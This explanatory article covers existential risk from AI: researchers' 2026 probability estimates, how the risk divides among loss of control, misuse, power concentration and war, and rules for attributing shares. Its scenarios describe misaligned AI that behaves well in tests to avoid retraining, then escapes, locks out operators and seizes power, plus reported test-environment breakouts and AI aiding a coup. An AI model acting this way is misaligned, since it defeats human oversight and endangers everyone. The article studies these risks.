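# Dividing existential risk from AI among its sources, and why personal estimates of it are unstable

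## Existential risk from AI, its sources, and what a probability of it expresses

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability that AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, within some stated period. People who work on the subject often give this probability as a percentage. Many also divide it among sources: AI systems that escape human control, people who use AI to kill, rulers who use it to make their power permanent, and war. One such estimate drew wide public attention in September 2026.

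On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026), which counts against the common suspicion that such warnings serve to inflate a company's value. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the ends their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Of the chance that AI kills all humans, he wrote, "I personally think it is >10%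 within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). In a follow-up post, he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems (Fox Business, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*).

Hubinger's figure is for a specific outcome, the death of every human, within ten years. Hubinger did not divide it by cause, although the follow-up points towards loss of control. Others who spoke up that week described related but different outcomes. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which is broader. He was posting in a personal capacity, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Paul Christiano,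 who joined OpenAI's board the same week, expected humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and added that "most people could die", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Neither of these outcomes is necessarily extinction, since some people could survive and a permanent loss of control need not kill anyone.

People informally call all such numbers p(doom), which obscures these differences. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explained. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", but comparing that with Hubinger's figure requires first deciding what counts as really bad.

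### Extinction, takeover and tyranny

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gave the usual definition of an existential risk as one that could bring the intelligent life that began on Earth to an early end, or drastically and permanently reduce its chances of developing well. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, sorted the possibilities by what remains afterwards: a world without humans, a world that has permanently lost civilisation, or a world whose civilisation is intact but locked into a terrible form.

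Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, distinguishes existential catastrophe from extinction. Extinction is not always a catastrophe in the relevant sense, since the physics of the universe will end humanity eventually, and a species that evolves into something equally intelligent and sentient has lost nothing that matters. People can also survive an existential catastrophe. A nuclear war might permanently reduce the survivors to subsistence, or an oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Greaves therefore uses premature extinction as a benchmark and counts any event that is about as bad, or worse. This builds a moral judgement into the definition, and Greaves accepts that people who doubt that extinction would be enormously bad will need another benchmark.

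The word "permanent" causes a further difficulty. Someone living shortly after a worldwide dictatorship took power could not know whether it would last, or therefore whether an existential catastrophe had happened. Greaves leans towards a definition based on expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. On that definition, a dictatorship that is very likely to last counts as an existential catastrophe from the beginning, even if it later happens to fall.

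Three outcomes of AI need separate names: extinction, AI takeover and lasting tyranny. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems (systems that pursue ends their developers and users did not intend) end up holding effectively all power, and humans may or may not survive. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance of extinction at only about 25% if a takeover happens, and the average share of living people killed at about half. Its reasoning is that an AI with all the power could kill everyone as a by-product of expanding its industry across the Earth, but sparing humans would probably delay it by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so a very slight motive to spare them might be enough. Takeover normally counts as an existential catastrophe even when people live through it, because the survivors would have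 lost the power to decide their own future. In a lasting tyranny, by contrast, a very small number of humans stay in charge, and the AI may be doing exactly what they want.

### Where the risk could come from

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot regain control. In a sudden version, a company sets its AI systems to design their successors. One generation is misaligned but behaves well in every test to avoid being retrained. Once in use, it copies itself to outside computers, locks out its operators and seizes infrastructure faster than anyone can respond. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged the systems of its time incapable of causing such a loss of control; they would need to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. However, Huamani recounts that in the summer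 of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken out of a testing environment and reached real computer systems without authorisation. These were small failures by developers to contain their models, far less serious than a takeover.

Loss of control could also happen gradually. Banks, ministries and manufacturers might hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, because the systems decide faster and more cheaply, and a firm that keeps people in charge would lose business to one that does not. Thirty years later, people might still hold the offices and sign the papers, but no longer understand the economy well enough to change its course, and nobody could run it without the machines. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. The gradual kind may lack the clear start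 and visible destruction of a catastrophe in the everyday sense, but *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* points out that the term "existential catastrophe" also covers slow-moving cases.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm. Chin describes how this could happen with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A malicious actor uses a model's capabilities, which could also serve beneficial research, to develop and release a weapon that kills large numbers of people. The model does what its user asks. Most attacks of this kind would fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Chin calls a risk catastrophic if it threatens, for instance, several million deaths. To destroy humanity's long-term prospects, an engineered pandemic would have to kill everyone or leave too few survivors to rebuild. A person can therefore be very worried about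 AI-assisted terrorism and still assign it little existential risk.

Power concentration means that a person or small group uses AI to gain lasting control over a country or the world. For example, a head of government might have AI systems that run the army, the police and the tax office and obey nobody else. Such a ruler would not depend, as earlier rulers did, on thousands of soldiers and officials who could refuse an order or change sides, and the AI systems would not age or lose interest. A dictatorship in one country would meet the definition of an existential catastrophe only if it spread or shaped the future of the rest of the world in some other way.

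AI could also make war more likely or worse. A state that expects a rival's AI to give it an unbeatable military advantage within a year has a reason to attack now. Automated command systems might leave leaders minutes instead of hours to find out that an alarm is false. A war that caused extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation would itself be an existential catastrophe. A smaller war might still raise the total risk by destroying the cooperation governments need to keep AI under control.

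### Credences, frequencies and conditional probabilities

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Bostrom understands the probability of an existential catastrophe roughly as the credence an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available. In his example, if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in a cave, it is unsafe for you to enter, even if the cave is in fact empty. If your credence in the lion is 10%, you think a lion is as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. The 10% reflects your information, since the cave either has a lion in it or does not. Betting odds are a common way to measure credences, but they fail here because nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct, as Bostrom noted in the earlier paper *Existential risks*.

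If 100 of the 10,000 patients who take a drug develop a rash, the observed frequency is 1%, and anyone who has the records will get the same answer. No such records exist for human extinction by AI. Hubinger's 10% is a credence, and critics such as Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, think it irresponsible to publish one with so little behind it. Evidence such as how models behave in tests and how fast they improve can still inform a credence, but no agreed formula turns that evidence into a percentage, so the estimate depends heavily on judgement. Axios reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has put the risk at 10 to 20%, told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

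A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another happens. Christiano's warning was conditional, since he described what would follow if someone built superintelligence without better alignment, without saying how likely anyone is to do so. Redwood Research's 25% is also conditional, because it is the probability of extinction given an AI takeover. Multiplying it by the probability of a takeover gives the overall probability of extinction through takeover. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is 20% likely and accepts the 25% should put extinction through takeover at 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5%, and takeover with survivors at the remaining 15%. This person could honestly give their p(doom) as 20% or 5%, depending on whether "doom" means any takeover or only extinction.

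Someone who accepts Redwood Research's estimate that an AI takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction must put the chance of takeover above 40% for extinction through takeover to exceed 10%. For extinction within a decade to exceed 10%, the chance of takeover would have to be higher still, because the 25% includes extinctions up to 300 years after the takeover. The 25% depends heavily on a guess that AI systems would be about 85% likely to have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive. One reader replied that they could put that likelihood at 10 to 15% at most. On that view, most takeovers would end in extinction, so a chance of takeover not far above 10% would be enough to put extinction above 10%. Two people could therefore agree on the chance of extinction while disagreeing by a factor of three or more about the chance of takeover.

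Conditional probabilities also show how a credence should allow for mistakes in the reasoning behind it, a point Bostrom emphasizes for very small risks. Suppose an analysis puts the probability of some disaster at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious error, in which case the disaster would be 1% likely. The possible error then contributes ten in a million, ten times the original estimate. Someone who thinks AI poses almost no existential risk therefore needs both an argument that the probability is tiny and great confidence that the argument is sound.

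### Why the division matters

Measures against one source of risk can do nothing about another. Chin's measures against intentional harm include checking who a company's customers are, detecting malicious use and strengthening security around models. For harm that originates with the AI itself, Chin suggests developing systems that do not act as autonomous agents, and making the activity of those that do visible. Checking customers does not protect against a model that deceives the company that trained it. Conversely, research that made every AI system obey its operator perfectly would remove the danger of AI takeover but would also give an aspiring dictator a more dependable tool.

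Rules have the same limits. According to Chin's summary, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It omits power concentration and war, so a developer could deal conscientiously with all four risks and still sell a government the means to rule without anyone's consent.

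Because money is limited, how the risk divides among its sources affects what is worth funding. A donor who thinks nearly all the risk comes from loss of control has little reason to pay for pandemic defences as a way to reduce it, while one who thinks misuse dominates has a strong reason. The division matters less for measures that could reduce several of the risks together, such as slowing the development of the most capable systems. The largest source also doesn't automatically deserve the most money. If nobody knows how to reduce it, the next million dollars may be better spent on a smaller source that modest spending can reduce.

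## What it means for a source to have a share of the risk

The claim that loss of control makes up half of the existential risk from AI could mean several things. It could describe the share by immediate cause, meaning that if a catastrophe happens, there is a 50% chance that loss of control directly causes it. It could describe the removal share, meaning that the total risk would fall by half if loss of control became impossible. A donor is more likely to want the marginal share, which is how far the total risk falls for each extra unit of effort spent on a source. The claim could also refer to the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how people might divide what they produce together. A source's Shapley value is the average amount by which the total risk rises when that source is added, taken over every possible order of adding the sources one at a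 time.

Other fields face the same choice. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from online marketing. A person sees a display advertisement, later clicks on a search advertisement, and buys. Advertisers commonly give the last click all the credit, although display advertisements make people respond more strongly to the search advertisements that follow. This rule credits only the immediate cause, so it can give no credit to the display advertisement even when the sale would not have happened without it.

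### An example with three sources

Suppose that over the next century loss of control has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, misuse 4% and power concentration 8%. These figures are made up, and each is the chance that the source would cause a catastrophe if nothing else did so first. Suppose also that the three are independent, so that whether one would cause a catastrophe gives no information about the others. The probability of avoiding all three is then 0.90 × 0.96 × 0.92 = 0.795, so the total risk is 20.5%. Adding the three chances gives 22%, which is too high because it double-counts futures in which more than one source would cause a catastrophe.

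Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely futures, of which 20,512 contain a catastrophe. Loss of control alone would strike in 8,832 of these, misuse alone in 3,312, and power concentration alone in 6,912. In the remaining 1,456, two or all three would strike. Eliminating loss of control would prevent catastrophe in the 8,832 futures where it is the only cause. In the other futures where it would strike, another source would still cause a catastrophe, so the total risk would fall by 8.8 percentage points, not 10. Eliminating misuse would lower the total by 3.3 points, and eliminating power concentration by 6.9. Before rounding, the three reductions add to 19.1 points, not 20.5. The other 1.5 points come from the futures where more than one source would strike, because eliminating any single source would not prevent catastrophe there.

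Statisticians call causes competing risks when one of them happening prevents the others from happening. A driver who dies in a crash at 40 cannot die of cancer at 70, so safer cars would mean more deaths from cancer. Existential catastrophes are also competing risks, since human extinction would rule out a later coup.

A source's share by immediate cause depends on timing, because in the 1,456 futures where more than one source would strike, only the first counts as the cause. Loss of control would account for 10 of the 20.5 points if it always came first, and 8.8 if it always came last. So a forecaster who concludes that engineered pandemics will become feasible years before superintelligence should raise the share of misuse, even if their view of how dangerous each would be by itself has not changed.

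With such low probabilities the timing matters little, but for a pessimist it can decide which source has the larger share. Suppose someone gives loss of control an 80% chance and misuse 50%, and treats them as independent, for a total risk of 90%. Misuse would cause 50 of those 90 points if it always came first, but only 10 if it always came second. The removal shares also cover much less of the total. Eliminating loss of control lowers the risk by 40 points and eliminating misuse lowers it by 10, which leaves 40 points that neither removal accounts for.

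The Shapley value avoids both the dependence on timing and the shortfall. In the three-source example, loss of control adds 10 points if it is counted first, 9.6 if it is counted second, after misuse, 9.2 if it is counted second, after power concentration, and 8.8 if it is counted last. Its average over the six possible orders is 9.41 points. Misuse gets 3.65 and power concentration 7.45, and the three shares add up to the full 20.51. When several sources would have caused a catastrophe in the same future, the Shapley value divides that future equally among them, so it matches the share by immediate cause if every order of arrival is equally likely.

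The reason to use this average is that no other method meets four reasonable demands, which the essay *Shapley values* (2019) lists: the parts must add up to the whole, equal contributors must get equal credit, the order of arrival must not matter, and a contributor that never makes a difference must get nothing. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), which divides an investment fund's results among the decisions behind them, uses a similar list and notes that any method satisfying it must give the Shapley value. The calculation requires the total for every combination of sources, which means eight totals for three sources and 1,024 for ten. A fund manager can simulate these totals, but for AI each one is a separate judgement about a world nobody has seen, such as one where power concentration is possible but loss of control and misuse are not.

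The marginal share requires another kind of information, which is how much extra money would help against each risk. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) uses the fact that the chance of surviving several independent risks is the product of the chances of surviving each. If *s* is the chance of surviving one risk and *a* is its addressability, meaning how much a unit of money raises *s*, then a little extra money raises overall survival in proportion to *a*/*s*. If two risks are equally addressable, the money does more good against the one humanity is less likely to survive. For example, if the chances of surviving two dangers were 4% and 40%, raising the 4% to 9% would do more than raising the 40% to 80%, because 9% × 40% is 3.6% and 4% × 80% is only 3.2%. Most people do not see this unaided. When 783 participants in the study divided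 an imaginary $100 million among three risks, they spread it too evenly and gave too little to the risks with the lowest chances of survival.

In the three-source example, survival is likely in every case, so this effect nearly vanishes. Cutting one percentage point from loss of control lowers the total by 0.88 points, and cutting one from misuse lowers it by 0.83. The best use of money then depends almost entirely on how far a given sum can reduce each risk. If $10 million could reduce misuse from 4% to 3% but loss of control only from 10% to 9.8%, spending it on misuse would lower the total nearly five times as much, although loss of control is the larger source under every other rule.

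| Source | Chance if nothing else strikes first | Share by immediate cause, depending on timing | Removal share | Fall in total if the source's chance falls by 1 point | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10 | 8.8 to 10.0 | 8.8 | 0.88 | 9.41 |
| Misuse | 4 | 3.3 to 4.0 | 3.3 | 0.83 | 3.65 |
| Power concentration | 8 | 6.9 to 8.0 | 6.9 | 0.86 | 7.45 |
| Sum before rounding | 22 | 20.5 | 19.1 | | 20.51 |

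All figures are percentage points of risk.

But the sources are probably not independent. A world with weak governments and careless companies is more exposed to all of them. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* objects to asking which existential risk is biggest, because the question treats the hazards as almost separate. The objection has force, as an extreme case shows. Suppose misuse would cause a catastrophe only in futures where power concentration would too, and power concentration only in futures where loss of control would. The separate chances are still 10% for loss of control, 4% for misuse and 8% for power concentration, but the total is now 10%. Eliminating misuse or power concentration would not lower the total, and eliminating loss of control would lower it only to 8%. Someone who reports three separate percentages has therefore not said how they divide the risk.

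### When two causes act together

Chin defines a risk source as something that can give rise to risk "alone or in combination", and the rules' results differ most for combinations. Suppose a misaligned AI system could seize power only if a war had first destroyed governments' ability to shut it down, and that the chance of both is 6%. Either preventing the war or aligning the AI would remove all of this risk, so each has a removal share of 100%, and the shares add up to 200%. Under the Shapley value, each gets half, because in either order the first source added contributes nothing and the second contributes all six percentage points. The immediate-cause rule assigns all of the risk to the AI and none to the war.

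In real cases, causes can act both separately and together. In the data that Luo and colleagues use, lung cancer developed in 0.12% of people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 0.95% of those who only smoked, 0.67% of those exposed only to asbestos, and 4.51% of those with both exposures. Among people with both, removing smoking would lower the rate by about 85%, and removing asbestos would lower it by about 79%. To divide responsibility, Luo and colleagues sort the cancers by which exposures made a difference. If only one did, they assign it all the responsibility. If both did, they assign half to each, and if the cancer would have developed anyway, they assign none to either. On average, smoking gets 51.77% of the responsibility and asbestos 45.57%, with 2.66% left for the patient's background risk. These are Shapley values, because averaging the risk each exposure adds over the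 two possible orders of adding them gives the same figures.

Removal shares can also be zero for every source, even when the sources together cause all the harm. The essay *Shapley values* describes ten people who each replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it. The first release does all the damage, so stopping any one person would change nothing, and each has a removal share of zero. Each person's Shapley value is a tenth. Ten companies could be in the same position if each would build a dangerous system when the other nine held back.

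The Shapley value is a weak guide to prevention because it gives two causes half each whether both are necessary or either would be enough. Stopping one cause prevents the catastrophe in the first case, so people can choose whichever is easier to stop, but it doesn't help in the second. The removal shares distinguish the two cases, since they are 100% each in the first and zero each in the second.

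The Shapley value also depends on how finely one divides the list of causes. If a takeover needs both misaligned AI and a race between developers, each gets half. If one counts commercial and military racing separately, and all three causes are necessary, misalignment's share drops to a third, though nothing in the world has changed. Its removal share stays at 100% however many kinds of racing one counts. *Shapley values* describes an imaginary vaccination campaign in which a charity that sends out reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations when the government counts as one participant, and for about 45,000 when it counts as ten necessary agencies.

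### Risk factors

In *The Precipice*, Ord distinguishes existential risks from existential risk factors. *Existential risk factor* defines a risk factor as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as anything that lowers it. Ord took the idea from public health, where researchers divide deaths among diseases but also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking does much of its harm by causing lung cancer, so it is not listed alongside lung cancer as a separate disease.

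Rivalry between great powers, Ord's main example, can add to the risk without killing anyone directly. It can lead governments to excuse developers from safety tests, hide accidents from each other, and hand weapons to AI systems they do not fully trust. In 2020, Ord put the total existential risk this century, from AI and everything else, at about one in six. Ord suggested that eliminating war between great powers might remove as much as a tenth of that total, which would be more than a percentage point.

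Rivalry needs separate treatment because it does all its harm through sources already in the three-source example. Suppose that without rivalry the chance of loss of control would be 6% instead of 10%, and that of power concentration 6% instead of 8%, with misuse unchanged. The total risk would then be 15.2% instead of 20.5%, so rivalry has a removal share of 5.3 points, more than misuse has, although rivalry is never the immediate cause. If rivalry were listed as a fourth source, the removal shares would add up to 24.4 points, more than the total risk, because the harm it does through other sources would be counted twice.

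Epidemiologists have a method for causes that work through other causes. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell, 2020) applies such a method to strokes, which a poor diet can cause both directly and by raising blood pressure. Removing poor diets from a population would also lower its blood pressure, so the calculation must include that drop before estimating what treating blood pressure would add. Ferguson and colleagues drew a diagram of which factors influence which, fitted it to data on stroke patients and healthy people from 32 countries, and simulated removing the factors one at a time, in many random orders. The average over all orders is the Shapley value, though epidemiologists use a different name for it. A similar calculation for AI would need a diagram connecting rivalry, haste, misalignment and misuse, and an estimate of the strength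 of each connection, but there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate them.

What counts as a factor also depends on which risk a person is working on. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* observes that someone who works on biological policy is likely to treat great-power conflict as an outside factor, while someone trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan may treat bioterrorism as one. War can likewise be either a source of existential risk from AI or a factor that raises the risk from other sources.

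### Structural causes

People often divide the dangers of AI into accidents, in which systems behave in unintended ways, and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that both categories focus attention on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They propose adding a structural perspective, which examines how technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives affect the technology. Some historians think Europe's railways helped cause the First World War, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect if it became good enough at tracking submarines and missiles to make a state fear for its nuclear deterrent. In a crisis, that state would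 be under pressure to escalate first, and the resulting war might not involve AI.

Incentives can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that sensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that reducing such risks also requires changing these pressures.

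Their central claim is that in many situations the risk would stay about the same if any one person or organisation behaved differently. In the terms used above, each individual has a removal share near zero, while the incentive they all face has a large one. An accounting by immediate cause must miss this, because an incentive is never the immediate cause. The removal share and the Shapley value can capture it only if someone lists the incentive as a source. Chin adds that in complex and tightly connected systems, small failures can combine into a disaster even when each part appears to work as it should, which makes it even harder to name one culprit.

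The structural view has its own difficulty, which is that broader causes tend to have larger removal shares. "Competition" or "humanity's failure to take the danger seriously" might each have a removal share close to 100%, yet nobody knows how to remove either. A large structural share is useful only when it leads to something narrower that people can change, such as a liability rule or an agreement between two governments.

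Part of the dispute is about blame. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader interprets the post to mean that a substantial part of the risk, perhaps most of it, could come from negligence, where nobody intends the harm but somebody should have prevented it. Such cases don't fit comfortably under "accident" or "misuse". The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. None of the four rules measures fault. Courts do assign fault, and their judgments can differ greatly from causal shares. In a British asbestos case that Luo and colleagues describe, workplace exposure had raised the risk by only about 18% above the general background, but the Supreme Court still assigned full responsibility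 to that exposure.

### A coup with misaligned AI, and a rushed race

Suppose a general uses misaligned AI systems to overthrow a government and then take control of the rest of the world. The systems help because the coup will put them in charge of the army, and five years later they take power from the general. The immediate cause of the catastrophe depends on when it happened. On the expected-value definition that Greaves favours, the coup was the catastrophe if it already made a terrible future very likely. Even then, it is unclear whether to count the coup as power concentration, because a human led it, or as loss of control, because the AI systems were always going to end up with the power.

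The removal shares depend on what would have happened instead. Without the coup, the systems might never have gained control of an army, in which case power concentration has a removal share of 100%. "Removing misalignment" has no definite meaning until we specify whom the aligned systems would obey. If they had been loyal to the general, the result would have been a lasting tyranny, so misalignment has a removal share of zero. If they had been loyal to the law, they would have refused to help, so its share is also 100%. The Shapley value has the same problem because it also depends on a judgement about what happens when each cause is absent. Power concentration gets the whole share if the aligned systems are loyal to the general, and each cause gets half if they are loyal to the law.

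In a simpler case, two rival states hurry their developers, one developer skips a round of tests, and a misaligned system that the tests would have caught escapes and takes power. Classified by immediate cause, this is loss of control. In the figures used earlier, rivalry raises the chance of loss of control from 6% to 10%. If other sources are left out, solving alignment would remove all 10 percentage points and ending the rivalry would remove 4. The Shapley value gives misalignment 8 points and rivalry 2. One forecaster might therefore write "loss of control, 10%" and another "loss of control, 8%; racing, 2%" even though they agree about every fact, so published divisions of the risk need careful comparison.

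### Choosing a rule

The share by immediate cause is the one to use when preparing to respond to the start of a catastrophe. A health ministry needs to know how likely it is to face a pathogen, and a data-centre operator needs to know how likely it is to face an escaped model. The removal share measures how much eliminating one source would reduce the risk, which is the most that any programme aimed only at that source could achieve. In the three-source example, even perfect safeguards against misuse would leave a risk of 17.2%.

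The marginal share is the right one for deciding how to spend the next million dollars, but it is also the hardest to estimate. Ord instead uses a principle of proportionality, under which the world should divide its resources among risks in proportion to what each contributes to the total, provided the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord did not justify this principle and made almost no attempt to estimate tractability. It argues that some evidence about tractability is available, since scientists understand biological risks fairly well and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation, while nobody has a precise account of how to align advanced AI. This criticism is fair, and it means that a donor could agree with Ord about the size of every risk and still reasonably divide money among them in quite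 different proportions.

Marginal reasoning can mislead when effort produces results only in large steps. If a treaty to slow AI development takes effect only once four governments have signed, money that wins the second signature has no visible effect, and a donor who looks only at the effect of the last dollar would stop too soon. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, call this general difficulty the problem of marginalism. They argue that the usual methods of comparing charities rely on an often false assumption about the size of benefits.

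The Shapley value is useful when the parts must add up to the whole, as in a chart of where the risk comes from. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to divide the risk of an extreme event, measured against a safe baseline, among the actions of many interacting agents. The essay *Shapley values* also recommends that people use it to choose projects. In its example, twenty people can either be indispensable members of one project worth 100 or each run a separate project worth 10. If they count what would be lost without them, each member of the joint project can claim the full 100, so all twenty join and produce 100 in total. If they use the Shapley value, each would get only 5 from joining, so they all work separately and produce 200. But if nineteen people have already committed to the joint project and will not leave, the twentieth adds 100 by joining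 and only 10 by working separately, and so should join. The Shapley value is therefore the better guide for a group that can still decide together, but a donor who cannot change what the others do should go by the difference their own choice makes.

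## How surveys and researchers have divided the risk

The best-known survey to divide existential risk from AI among its sources dates from August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) contacted 135 researchers who worked on AI safety or governance, either independently or at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy, and 75 replied. Respondents were asked to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to give the probability that it had taken the form of each of five scenarios or some other one. The answers are therefore shares of the risk, so someone who thought such a catastrophe very unlikely could give the same answers as someone who thought it almost certain.

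### The 2020 survey

Three of the five scenarios involved misaligned AI. In "Superintelligence", named after Bostrom's 2014 book, a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The other two come from Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In Part 2, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) that such systems would behave well while this kept them in use, and might all turn to their real goals at once if some upheaval weakened human control. In Part 1, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, as when a robot police officer lowers the crime rate by making crimes harder to report. The remaining two scenarios were a war that would not have become an existential catastrophe without developments in AI,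 and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". The near-equal medians may partly reflect the list of options itself, and respondents disagreed a great deal. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. For "Superintelligence", answers were on average 13 percentage points from the mean. If respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, that distance would have been about 28 points, so the actual spread was almost half of what complete polarisation would produce.

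Respondents also had little confidence in their own answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the kind of certainty people have about a fair die). In 2020, "other" had the highest median of the options and was also the one researchers had examined least. Some of the respondents who gave it weight described what they had in mind, and Clarke and colleagues note that most of these scenarios had no public write-up.

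The median respondent gave the three misaligned-AI scenarios a combined probability of 50%, although the separate medians for those scenarios add up to at most 37.5%. Both figures can be right, because separate medians need not add up to the median of the total. Suppose three people each give 60% to a different one of the three scenarios and 5% to each of the other two. The median for every scenario is then 5%, and the three medians add up to 15%, but each person has put 70% on the three together. The 50% is therefore the better measure of how much of the risk these researchers attributed to misaligned AI. It may be slightly low, since some of the "other" scenarios could also have involved misaligned AI.

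Clarke and colleagues did not publish the total risk, but Alexander, who had access to the full paper, reports that the median respondent put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. People who worked on policy gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, and people who worked on the technology gave more to failures of alignment, but these differences were on the order of 10% against 15%. The 10% median covered catastrophes of every kind, so it does not support Alexander's conclusion that even people in the field mostly gave about 10% to human extinction by unaligned AI. Someone who gave the median answer to both questions would put catastrophe from misaligned AI at 5%, and extinction from it lower still.

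The survey defined an existential catastrophe "due to AI" very broadly, as any that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader commenting on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented, had anyone built one. The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. One of them guessed that few respondents had thought of them. If some did, that would have raised the estimates for "other", because the war scenario covered only wars that developments in AI had made worse. The ambiguity remained even though, according to *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, the organisers had revised the questions in about ten trial walkthroughs.

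The survey follows the share by immediate cause more closely than the other three rules for dividing a risk, since each catastrophe was supposed to count under only one scenario. The instructions settled some of the overlaps between scenarios. A catastrophe that fitted both parts of Christiano's essay counted under Part 2, and misuse during a war that AI had brought about counted under war. The organisers accept that other overlaps remained.

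One reader tried to turn the answers into priorities by matching each scenario to a field of work, and calculated that research on cooperation was about half as important as research on the hardest alignment problems. One of the organisers objected that respondents were very uncertain, that the scenarios overlapped, and that better cooperation would probably reduce both war and misalignment. The reader answered that uncertainty is no reason to discard the only figures available. That seems right, but it doesn't address the point about cooperation, which holds however certain the respondents were. If cooperation also reduces misalignment, how often war is the immediate cause of a catastrophe is a poor guide to how much cooperation would lower the total risk.

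Of the respondents, 69% had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since they entered the field. Clarke and colleagues warn that these respondents may find the scenario itself just as plausible as before but now expect something else to happen first, which would also lower its probability because the risks compete.

### Christiano's 46%

In 2023 Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, published a set of personal estimates after people misread some figures he had quoted on a podcast. They were best guesses, he wrote, and he would give different numbers on different days. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future at 46%, within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. This total has three parts that do not overlap:

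- 22% for an AI takeover. In 15 of these points the systems that take over are ones that humans built, and in the other 7 they are smarter successors that AI systems built later.
- 9% for extinction without a takeover, for example through more destructive war or terrorism.
- 15% for failures that leave people alive, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, or a society that drives itself mad.

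Dividing each part by 46 gives takeover 48% of the risk, other extinction 20% and other failures 33%, with rounding. Power concentration has no figure of its own. A lasting dictatorship would fall within the 15%, along with dangers unrelated to dictatorship. One reader objected that some dictatorships fit nowhere in this scheme, because a tyranny that lasted a thousand years and then ended would be neither a good future nor an irreversible loss.

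Christiano also estimated deaths. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes. Takeover therefore accounts for 55% of the risk of mass death, compared with 48% of the risk of a ruined future. These shares are close because counting only mass deaths within the ten years cuts the takeover risk from 22 points to 11 and also removes the other failures that leave people alive. The share of takeovers that eventually kill most people could be higher than half, because some could do so after the ten years are over.

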